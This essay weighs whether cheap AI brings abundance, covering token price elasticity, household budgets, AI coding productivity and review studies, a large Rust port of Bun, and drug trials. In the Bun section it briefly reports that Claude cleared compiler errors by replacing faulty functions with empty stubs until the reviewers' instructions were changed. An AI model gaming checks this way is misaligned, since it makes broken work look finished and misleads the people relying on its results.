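*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the elasticity by comparing how usage moved when one of several companies hosting the same open model changed its price. A 1 per cent price cut brought that host about 1.1 per cent more use. Some of those customers came from rival hosts, so the elasticity for the whole market must be lower, probably below 1. But the margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, which is wide enough to include very different futures for the industry. The paper also measures responses to day-to-day prices, and a firm may need a year or more to find new uses for a cheaper tool.

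Over longer periods, usage has grown enormously. Google reported processing 480 trillion tokens a month in spring 2025, about fifty times as many as a year earlier, and 1.3 quadrillion by the autumn. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' yearly spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. They also found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen a thousandfold in two years, while the average price people paid per token hardly changed, because customers had used the savings to move to better models. This growth doesn't reveal the elasticity, because the models were also improving, and people might have spent more on better models even if prices hadn't fallen.

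In 2026 the signs became mixed. Technology companies went through a craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta ran an internal contest, and that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, expected a $500,000 engineer to use $250,000 of tokens. The craze raised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic, then faded when customers saw that heavy use wasn't always useful. Ordinary bills were much lower. The founder of a 700-person software company told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that $2,000 a month per employee would be easy to accept, since his engineers cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year. At that level tokens add 6 to 12 per cent to the cost of an engineer, compared with 50 per cent at the level Huang expected.

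In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled although the price of a token had dropped more than 90 per cent since 2023. But the index it relied on tracks the average price of the tokens people buy, not how many they buy. That index has since started to fall. In September, Fortune (2026) described tokens as increasingly interchangeable, like salt or wheat, and quoted an economist at the payments company Ramp who saw several measures turning negative at once. The trading firm Citadel Securities was more hopeful, arguing that if customers are switching to cheaper models where they don't need the best, each dollar buys more and total use of data centres can keep rising. A falling average price is compatible with either view, so Quiggin's question remains open.

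Elasticity would strongly affect who gets the gains. If it is low, users keep the benefit of cheap intelligence and lenders take the losses. Fortune cites a Morgan Stanley warning that up to $300 billion of bonds would be vulnerable if token prices are lower than expected, because the bonds financed data centres that companies had built before signing tenants. *Jevons or Bust*, a newsletter from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, compares the danger with America's shale boom, in which drillers paid heavily for wells whose income soon levelled off. Losses that large would also slow AI development, because developers need investors to pay for the next generation of models.

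### Why other prices rise

Quiggin wrote most of his essay in 2005, as a review of a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. His copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship to deliver one a century earlier. Yet by 2005 he could download shelves of books in minutes for a few cents.

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why services become more expensive when their productivity doesn't grow. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has risen many times over because orchestras must compete for workers with industries that have become far more productive. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease.

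Suppose a programmer and a care worker both earn $30 an hour, so a program that takes ten hours to write costs $300 and an hour of care costs $30. AI then lets the programmer write the program in two hours. Software firms compete for staff and raise pay to $45 an hour, and care homes have to match it or lose their workers. The program now costs $90, while an hour of the same care costs $45, 50 per cent more than before.

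Baumol didn't think this made society poorer. In the example, an hour of care still costs an hour's wages, while the program costs two hours' wages instead of ten, so workers can afford more of both. But people whose income doesn't rise with wages, such as pensioners with fixed savings, need the most care and do lose.

The mechanism also depends on AI making programmers more valuable. If AI replaced them, many would look for other work and push down pay in care homes. Care would then get cheaper because carers earned less, which is not what people usually mean by abundance.

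Rent rises for a different reason. Nobody can make more land in the middle of a city, and planning laws often prevent people from building more homes there. When incomes rise, buyers bid against one another for the same homes, and much of the gain goes to the owners. Cowen put this to Altman, who agreed that housing "looks super hard" and said he saw no direct way for AI to solve it soon.

### A household budget

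In recent years the average American household has spent about a third of its budget on housing, a sixth on transport and an eighth on food, according to the US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey. The table below adds a guess at how much of each cost is desk work that AI might do, such as mortgage paperwork, car design, insurance claims, much of medical administration and some diagnosis. The guesses are meant to be generous.

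| Spending | Share of budget | Desk work within it (guess) | Saving if desk work were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 33% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Transport | 17% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Food | 13% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Insurance and pensions | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Health care | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 17% | 30% | 5.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.0% |

If desk work were free and businesses passed on every saving to customers, the household could buy the same things for 15 per cent less. Halving the cost of housing would save it slightly more. A poorer family, which spends a larger share of its money on rent and food, would save less than the average. Doubling all the guesses would raise the saving to 30 per cent, but the household would still need most of its current budget.

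The savings also shrink quickly. If desk work becomes ten times cheaper, the household saves 13.5 per cent. If it becomes ten times cheaper again, the household saves only a further 1.35 per cent, and almost nothing is left to save after that. Even large further advances in AI could therefore make little difference to the household's bills. For similar reasons, whatever AI cannot speed up may hold back total output.

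This budget counts only what people already buy, so it understates the benefits of AI. Hardly any families pay for a private tutor or ask a lawyer to read their tenancy agreement. If AI does these things well for a few cents, families are better off even if their rent stays the same. Much of the benefit of cheap AI may take this form. But these new services don't reduce a family's existing bills, so they don't help a family that can't afford its rent to pay it.

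### Robots and cheap energy

Optimists reply that AI won't be limited to desk work. Altman expects robots to take on physical work as well, and he writes that with abundant energy and intelligence people can "theoretically have anything else". If robots could build houses, pick fruit and bathe patients, those jobs would need fewer human hours. Baumol's cost disease, which describes work that nobody has found a way to speed up, would then apply to them less.

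How far prices would fall depends on what each price consists of. If a house sells for $500,000, with $300,000 for construction and $200,000 for the land and permission to build on it, robots that halve the cost of construction would lower the price to $350,000, or by 30 per cent. In an expensive city, the same building might stand on land worth $700,000. Its price would then fall from $1 million to $850,000, only 15 per cent, and if buyers have grown richer in the meantime, they may bid up the land by more than the $150,000 saved. Altman's essay lists "good governance" alongside energy and intelligence as a condition of abundance, and for housing it may matter more than the other two.

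Altman's forecasts in Conversations with Tyler are more modest than the essay. He said he would be very disappointed if food weren't cheaper within a decade, though Cowen pointed out that more expensive energy could raise food prices at first. Altman also bet that health care spending would fall a bit, as cheap cures replace expensive treatment for chronic disease. Cowen expected people to spend a lot more, because new treatments would keep them alive to 98, paying for care all the while. Both could be right about medicine and still disagree about total spending, since a treatment can get cheaper while people buy more treatments.

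Altman also expected status goods to become more expensive. People want the best table in the restaurant partly because others can't have it, and robots can't make more of it.

### Prices on a gradual and a sudden path

If desk work becomes ten times cheaper over ten years at a steady rate, its price falls by about 21 per cent a year. The household in the table saves about 3 per cent of its budget in the first year and less than an additional half a per cent in the tenth. On a sudden path, it saves 13.5 per cent within a year. After ten years, the saving is the same share of its budget on both paths, if companies pass on their savings equally quickly.

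Speed matters more for the prices of things that AI uses, such as electricity. Power stations and grid connections take years to build. On a gradual path, utilities can see demand coming and build for it, so electricity may stay affordable. On a sudden path, demand rises before supply can, and households have to compete with data centres for power. Those who already owned power stations and suitable land would collect much of the gain from the shortage.

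A sudden fall in price could also hurt the companies that caused it. Suppose the elasticity of demand for AI is 0.8 within a year, because customers need time to change how they work, and 1.3 over a decade. A tenfold price fall within a year would cut total spending on AI by more than a third. The same fall spread over ten years would double it. A developer with large debts could survive the gradual fall but go bankrupt in the sudden one, unless its systems were capable enough to find new uses without customers' help.

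The delay between cheap AI thinking and capable robots matters more for most household bills than how quickly either arrives. If machines that can build a house or care for a patient arrive ten years after machines that can give excellent advice, rent will stay high for those ten years even though advice is cheap, whether the price of advice fell overnight or gradually.

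## Software development, where AI work is already cheap

Software should be the easiest place for cheap intelligence to produce abundance. It needs no land or building materials, copies cost almost nothing, and nearly all the work is done at a desk. Programming was also the first trade in which AI work became both cheap and good. If cheap intelligence leads to abundance, people should by now have a much larger supply of useful software.

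Before a piece of software is useful to anyone, someone decides what to build, a programmer writes it, a colleague reviews it, and the company releases it. Users then have to hear about it and decide that it is worth their time. AI has sped up some of these steps much more than others.

### From code to release

The first widely used AI programming tools were autocomplete tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at three companies and found that those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, with a margin of error from about 6 to 46 per cent.

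Agents, which write and edit whole files on request, have larger effects. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared how output changed for each new user of an AI tool and for a similarly active developer from one year earlier. They used earlier developers because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI privately.

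| Output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working under supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to the main code) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The cumulative gain, including from agents that work unattended, was 180 per cent for commits, 50 per cent for projects and 30 per cent for releases.

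The 180 per cent figure overstates the rise in total output because it averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 per cent, but their combined output rises by only 11 per cent. Supervised agents raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 per cent among the most active.

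People may also take up a new tool just as they are about to get busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by about 23 per cent, too little to explain the results for agents. The estimate for releases is less certain because it covers only the minority of developers who had recently released something, and it ranges from 29 per cent for users of Anthropic's Claude Code to almost nothing for users of OpenAI's Codex. The study also covers only public code, but the gains clearly shrink between writing and release.

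### Review

Companies keep most of their code private, so a study from inside one is a useful complement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double within a year the number of pull requests they merged into the main code. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of all pull requests to AI.

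Some of that doubling may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among developers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 46 per cent at the level of use reached by April 2026. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between 14 and 42 per cent. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and the researchers regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

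The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, which is an easy way to inflate the count when management tracks it. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell how valuable the additional code was.

Human review did not keep pace with the growth in code. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by only half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review spread from 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. When humans reviewed AI-written changes, approval took about 20 per cent longer than for other changes of the same size.

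The company therefore got around the bottleneck partly by having people read less of the code. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the study didn't measure outages or whether the code was becoming harder to maintain. If the automated reviewers miss serious problems, the company may not find out for years, and by then few of its engineers will have read that code.

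The tools also cost more. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, or from under $2 to nearly $20 per pull request. They are still good value, because for an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, a 46 per cent gain in output cuts the pay per pull request from about $790 to $540.

### Being noticed and adopted

Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in app stores. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Releases on Google's store for Android phones partly recovered after a long decline.

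The researchers added up the downloads, or ratings for iPhone apps, that each month's new apps received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

The researchers conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching people. They are probably right, but the same figures are consistent with a modest benefit. If the number of new iPhone apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen from about 8,400 to 11,200. An app that thirty people find indispensable hardly affects the total. App store figures also exclude software that companies write for themselves and small programs that people make for their own use, where AI coding might help most.

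Either the new apps are worse than the old ones, or people have no more time to find and try them than before. The data don't show which explanation is right. Better AI could fix the first problem, but it's much less clear that it could fix the second.

### The Bun port

The strongest evidence for much larger gains comes from one project, Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs that is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage much of the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move it to Rust, a language that catches many such mistakes before a program runs. He finished the port in 11 days with AI. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that without AI it would have taken three engineers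 who knew the code about a year, and says his team would never have done it.

Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Anthropic's Claude how to translate one language into the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. An early version had about 16,000 compiler errors. Claude removed some of them by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. By the end, the code passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks, on all six platforms.

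The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the port took roughly a hundredth of the engineers' time it would have taken by hand. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed, and it fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

Sumner has a stake in the story, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, before its release. Few others could have done the same in May. But Willison (2026) supports part of his account. He inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found evidence that it was running on the new version.

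The project was also unusually well suited to AI. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that repeating it would take a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thought the price was "an incredible deal" but also that Fable worked best on focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Most new software has no such measure, because nobody knows exactly what it should do until people have tried it.

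| Step | Software in the two studies | The Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Specify | Not measured | The old code already showed what to build |
| Write | Much faster | 11 days instead of about a year |
| Review | Automated review grew, human review thinned | AI reviewers, existing tests and one engineer |
| Release | 20 to 30% more releases | Still a preview two months later |
| Be noticed | A smaller share of new apps found an audience | Bun was already well known |
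| Be adopted | No rise in total use of new apps | Existing users only had to update |

Even with these advantages, releasing the new code took longer than writing it. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. But on 19 July, Willison found that Bun's latest standard release was still the old version. By then, the team had spent six times as long preparing the release as Sumner had spent on the port.

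### Permanent limits or slow reorganisation

This evidence could mean that the bottlenecks are permanent, because more code is a poor substitute for human judgement about code. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to their autocomplete results and put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25. At that value, even unlimited code would raise output at the next step by only about 59 per cent.

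But this estimate comes from programmers who took up autocomplete in 2022 and mostly kept working as before. When the researchers applied it to supervised agents, it predicted much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than they had observed. Agents also help with some of the later steps, so the bottleneck has already moved. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the bottleneck will last, though it is good evidence that there was one at the time.

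The other possible explanation is that firms have not yet reorganised. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from a central engine through shafts and belts. When owners first adopted electricity, many replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. The big productivity gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order of the work. On this view, a company that buys AI agents but still has a colleague approve every change is missing the larger gains because it has not reorganised its work.

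Mert Demirer and colleagues make a similar comparison with office computers, which raised productivity only after a delay and alongside new skills and ways of working. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer recommends reorganising into smaller teams and moving people towards the late steps, such as release and maintenance.

The two readings may be right about different steps. Review looks more likely than users' attention to be a temporary limit, because a company can reorganise how it reviews and releases code but can't give its customers more time.

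Several kinds of later evidence would help to decide:

- New companies have no old habits to change. If they release far more widely used software per employee than established companies with the same tools, slow reorganisation is the better explanation. There is a hint of this in the study by He and colleagues, where adoption raised output by 44 per cent in newer code and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older code, but the newer code also used more modern technology.
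- If companies that cut back human review later suffer more outages and security failures, human review was doing necessary work. If they don't, much of it was a habit.
- If releases catch up with code over several years but total use stays flat, including use of companies' internal software, the limit lies with users.

A gradual take-off would give firms time to reorganise between generations of tools. In a sudden one, unreviewed code would pile up unless AI could also review it, and firms would be under pressure to accept it without review.

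### An abrupt change for programmers

In a field trial cited by He and colleagues, experienced developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools from early 2025 than without them. Little more than a year later, AI was writing most of the code at the company He and colleagues studied. Models had improved over several releases, but no single improvement was large enough to explain such a change in how developers worked.

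A steady improvement in AI can abruptly change how people work when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, and asking an AI to do it and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the AI fails, she does the task herself. With a success rate of 30 per cent, using the AI takes her 62 minutes on average, so she should never use it. At 40 per cent it takes 56 minutes, so she should use it every time, even though it saves her only four minutes per task.

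This would explain why developers took up AI so much faster than their output grew. At the company He and colleagues studied, a developer's output rose by only about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double. The researchers associate most of the later growth with accumulated use, though they can't separate it from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues think the models mattered more, because gains among early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If they are right, programmers who have already learned to use the tools could still face abrupt changes when new models are released. Neither team measured the effect on hiring, including the hiring of young programmers.

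## New medicines, where trials take longer than ideas

When Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, he could check the new code with an existing suite of tests. Drugs have no equivalent, so researchers have to give them to people and wait, often for years, to learn whether they work. Drug development therefore shows how much extra intelligence helps when reasoning alone can't provide the answer.

### Amodei's compressed century

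The best-known optimistic case is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He asks what "powerful AI", which he defines there and in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, would do in the five to ten years after it arrives. He pictures it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks experiments and hardware take too long for these geniuses to transform the world within days, but he finds it just as implausible that they would add very little.

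Amodei borrows an idea from economics to argue that extra intelligence adds little where something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In biology, he thinks clean data is scarce and experiments take time because cells and animals grow at their own pace. The complexity of the body makes both problems worse, and human trials add bureaucracy. He expects AI to get around many of these limits over the years, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments.

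His forecast depends on how often biologists make major discoveries. He reckons about one a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks far more talent could multiply that rate by ten or more, because these discoveries often come from the same few people and could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue them at the same time. A tenfold rate would give 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, since some experiments have to follow others.

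The CRISPR example is suggestive, but recognizing CRISPR's importance looks easier in hindsight than it was. Biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of curious facts about bacteria and could not tell which would matter.

Five to ten years counts as a gradual take-off, though a very quick one. In a footnote, Amodei predicts that some readers will find his picture tame, and answers that this is good because his pace is probably close to the most that society can absorb. Some readers on the forum LessWrong objected. One asked how he could be confident that the bottlenecks would still slow progress when many times more intellectual labour was available than civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

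### What instant discovery would save

According to Owl Posting's *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI*, a new drug spends four to seven years in laboratory and animal testing, then an average of 10.5 years in clinical trials. The trials have three phases. The table uses figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

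| Stage | Participants | Typical length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | None | 4 to 7 years | |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2: signs that it works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3: proof at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |

Even the longest of these trials add up to less than seven years, so a good part of the 10.5 years must go to planning, gaps between trials and the regulator's review. The cost is less certain. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites $2.6 billion per drug, while Swissinfo's *AI's next pharma challenge* gives roughly $1 billion to $2 billion.

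If AI cut discovery and animal testing from 5.5 years to nothing, developing a drug would take 10.5 years instead of 16. That would save about a third of the time and make development one and a half times as fast. Across the full range of four to seven years for this stage, the saving would be 28 to 40 per cent. The real saving would be smaller, because safety tests on animals take months however good the idea is. To make the whole process ten times as fast, trials and review would also have to shrink from 10.5 years to 1.6.

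If ten times as many drugs entered trials each year, ten times as many could eventually come out, even if each drug took as long as it does now. Amodei has this in mind when he describes an unavoidable delay combined with "massive parallelism". But his forecast covers only ten years. At today's average speed, a drug that entered trials on the first day of that decade would reach patients six months after it ended.

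Trials have also been getting slower. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* reports that their timelines have grown by more than a third in a decade. The number of outcomes that trials set out to measure rose by 215 per cent from 2001 to 2020, according to Drug Discovery News' *The clinical trial enterprise*. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for faster trials, discusses "Eroom's law", the observation that the inflation-adjusted cost of a new drug has doubled roughly every nine years since the 1950s. At that rate, the cost rises about a hundredfold in sixty years. Biology advanced enormously over the same period, so better science doesn't guarantee cheaper medicines.

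### Fewer failures

Better selection of drug candidates is a stronger argument for optimism than faster discovery. Most drugs that enter trials fail, so an AI that chose better ones to test would prevent a great deal of waste.

The size of the benefit depends on the current failure rate, and the sources disagree about that rate in Phase 3. The FDA's figures imply that about 6 per cent of drugs entering trials get through all three phases. *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo's 2026 reply to Amodei, puts the average Phase 3 success rate at 57.8 per cent. With that rate, overall success would be about 13 per cent, though Teslo's own overall figure is about 10 per cent. The next table uses her Phase 3 rate, then halves the failure rate in every phase.

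| Of 100 drugs that enter trials | Now | With half the failures in each phase |
|---|---|---|
| Reach Phase 2 | 70 | 85 |
| Reach Phase 3 | 23 | 57 |
| Pass Phase 3 | 13 | 45 |

Raising the success rate from 13 to 45 per cent would more than triple the number of drugs that succeed. Halving the overall failure rate, from 90 to 45 per cent, would give five and a half times as many. No individual drug would get through any sooner, but patients may still get a treatment much earlier. Suppose researchers working on a neglected disease can afford to test only one drug at a time, and each failure takes four years to show. At a 13 per cent success rate, they should expect six or seven failures before a success, which would take about 26 years. At 45 per cent, they should expect about one failure, which would take about five years. They would save 21 years, nearly four times what instant discovery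 would save them. The saving is smaller for a disease on which many companies already work in parallel.

Better drug candidates also create more work for the trial system. The number of Phase 3 trials, by far the largest kind, rises from 23 to 57. Each approved drug needs fewer of them, about 1.3 instead of 1.7, but the trials still need more than twice as many volunteers in total.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, shows that good drug candidates aren't enough to attract investment. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way as women after menopause, so researchers can tell in advance which drugs are likely to work. Teslo reports that 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Their failure rate is well under half the average, which is what optimists hope AI will achieve for other diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures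 are rare and unpredictable, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Cheap older treatments may also have put companies off.

### Whether excellent drugs pass faster

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge trial to distinguish that from chance. The statistics support him, since a trial comparing the averages of two equal groups needs roughly 16/d² patients in each, where d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation among patients. A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, compared with 25 for a drug four times as effective.

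Proving that a drug is safe takes many patients, however well it works. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, doctors can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. With 50 patients, they can rule out only harms that affect more than about one in 17. If a side effect takes two years to appear, the trial has to last at least two years to detect it.

Amodei cites the mRNA COVID vaccines as an example of fast approval. He says they were approved in nine months and should have been approved in about two. The vaccines were very effective, but they also moved quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough trial participants fell ill within months to show whether the vaccines worked, and because governments paid to run several steps at once. A drug for Alzheimer's disease would have neither of these advantages.

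In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculates that trials will take one year as AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Doctors still have to recruit patients and wait for the disease to run its course. She accepts that very good results can stop a trial early, but doesn't think this is a general solution.

Teslo adds that the knowledge AI lacks comes mostly from trials. Developers train today's drug-design systems mainly on data from cells in dishes and from animals, which often respond differently from people. Better predictions require human data, so AI can improve only as fast as small, early trials supply that data. Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee approves them, without a second review by the regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that dosing starts there about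 twice as quickly as in America. She would like America to copy Australia's approach.

She would also let more trials use surrogate endpoints, which are early signs that reliably predict the outcome patients care about. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. AI could help find such signs, but researchers took 12 years to get bone density through the official process, mainly because companies held the data separately and nobody had much reason to pay for the work. DCRI (2026), a clinical research institute at Duke University, similarly concluded after a meeting of experts that barriers to putting AI into practice now hold it back more than technical limits do.

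### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis from the Japanese company Takeda. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo. The FDA expects to decide in early 2027.

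Nimbus Therapeutics identified zasocitinib in 2020, so even a prompt approval will have taken six or seven years, although the drug should suit Amodei's argument well. It has a large effect, patients show it within four months, and the FDA has given it a priority review. It's also debatable whether AI deserves the credit. Nimbus used physics simulations together with machine learning, and its research president says that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

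Rentosertib has a better claim to the label. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on a placebo. These results are good, but the trial was small and short, and such results often shrink in larger trials. Phase 3 began in September 2026 with a planned 320 patients in China. Each will take the drug or a placebo for one year, but the main results aren't due until October 2029. The other two years are mostly for recruiting patients and finishing the paperwork and analysis. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3, if all goes well (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

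A third drug, Generate Biomedicines' antibody for severe asthma, entered Phase 3 in January 2026. The company needs 786 people for each of two trials and expects to recruit until the first half of 2028.

There have been failures too, including a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that Bilodeau says did not get past an early trial. She reports that AI drugs have so far done better than others in Phase 1, though the advantage might not last. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a drug. The more important test for AI is Phase 2, where two-thirds of candidates fail, many because they don't work in humans.

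### Diminishing returns to intelligence

In July 2026 the economist Noah Smith asked "What will more intelligence actually do for us?" on his blog, Noahpinion. AI had just disproved a mathematical conjecture that had stood for 87 years, yet people were still commuting to the same jobs. Smith collected several explanations for this, which differ on what limits AI's practical effects.

Teslo, whom he quotes, blames institutions and other sources of friction. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, suspects a limit in reasoning itself. He compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which matters less and less as the ball nears a perfect sphere. On this view, the best human thinkers are already fairly close to the limit, especially with computers and notebooks to help them.

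In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some events, such as elections, involve so much chance that nobody can predict them much better than trained people already do. Smith adds that even a world without chance can be unpredictable if small errors grow. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only ten days.

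The investor Clifford Sosin thinks the obstacle is a shortage of facts. In his view, reasoning fills the gaps between things people already know, which it does superbly in mathematics and coding, but it can't supply new facts about a complicated system. *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, a short commentary on Sosin's essay, classes biology as such a system, along with materials and economies.

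Smith accepts that all this may be true but still expects large gains, mainly because people can copy machine minds. The number of human thinkers depends on the birth rate, whereas anyone with the money can build another data centre and run more AI workers. Even if no machine ever thinks much better than a good scientist, millions of them would get far more done. A reader of Noahpinion objected that capital also has diminishing returns, which is why firms don't keep buying machines forever.

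Copying AIs is a good answer to Chollet because it doesn't require any single mind to be exceptional, but it's only a partial answer to Sosin. A million AI biologists could plan a million experiments at once, but each experiment would take as long as before, and those on humans would need volunteers. Once there are enough AI biologists to plan every trial that hospitals can run, adding another million would help very little.

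Another of Smith's ideas, from the full post republished by Asia Times, suits medicine better. He suggests that some things follow "cloud laws", patterns too complicated for a person to grasp but not for a computer. Language seems to work this way, since AI writes fluently although linguists never reduced conversation to simple rules. If the human body does too, AI might one day predict a drug's effects well enough to replace some trials. But language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and there is no comparable record of how people respond to drugs they have never taken. Teslo's point about data from human trials applies here too.

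### Which limits ease with time

Sosin's objection counts heavily against a sudden take-off but much less against a gradual one. In a one-year take-off, researchers could barely finish one trial like rentosertib's, even if they found all the patients on the first day. In thirty years, they could take nearly three generations of drugs through trials at today's pace, each drawing on the results of the last. The need for new facts would then set the speed of progress without stopping it. The same is true of slow diseases, because a ten-year study of ageing fits within a thirty-year take-off.

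The institutional bottlenecks Teslo describes could affect both a gradual and a sudden singularity. Thirty years is long enough to reform trial regulation, but reform isn't guaranteed. Trials became slower over the past decade despite constant complaints from the industry.

Chollet's limit, if it exists, applies to both a gradual and a sudden singularity, because extra time adds little to something already near its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to both, because chance doesn't diminish with time. But their argument matters less for inventing drugs than for forecasting elections. A large trial can show that a drug halves the number of patients who break a hip, even though no doctor can predict which patients will.

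Slow trials would also give health services years of warning, though they wouldn't necessarily make the change gradual. If AI designed a hundred excellent drugs in one month and trials had room for all of them, they would all reach pharmacies at around the same time, about ten years later. But many would have to wait for a trial, because more than half of trial sites are already short of capacity, according to Bain.

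The queue for trials would affect who benefits. Investors prefer diseases for which trials can quickly show whether a drug works. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers, where regulators usually accept early signs of success, attracted 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. If AI supplies plenty of good drug candidates while trials stay slow, people with fast-moving diseases will probably gain first. Prices may not fall much at first, because a company with a patent charges what buyers will pay, even if the drug cost little to discover.

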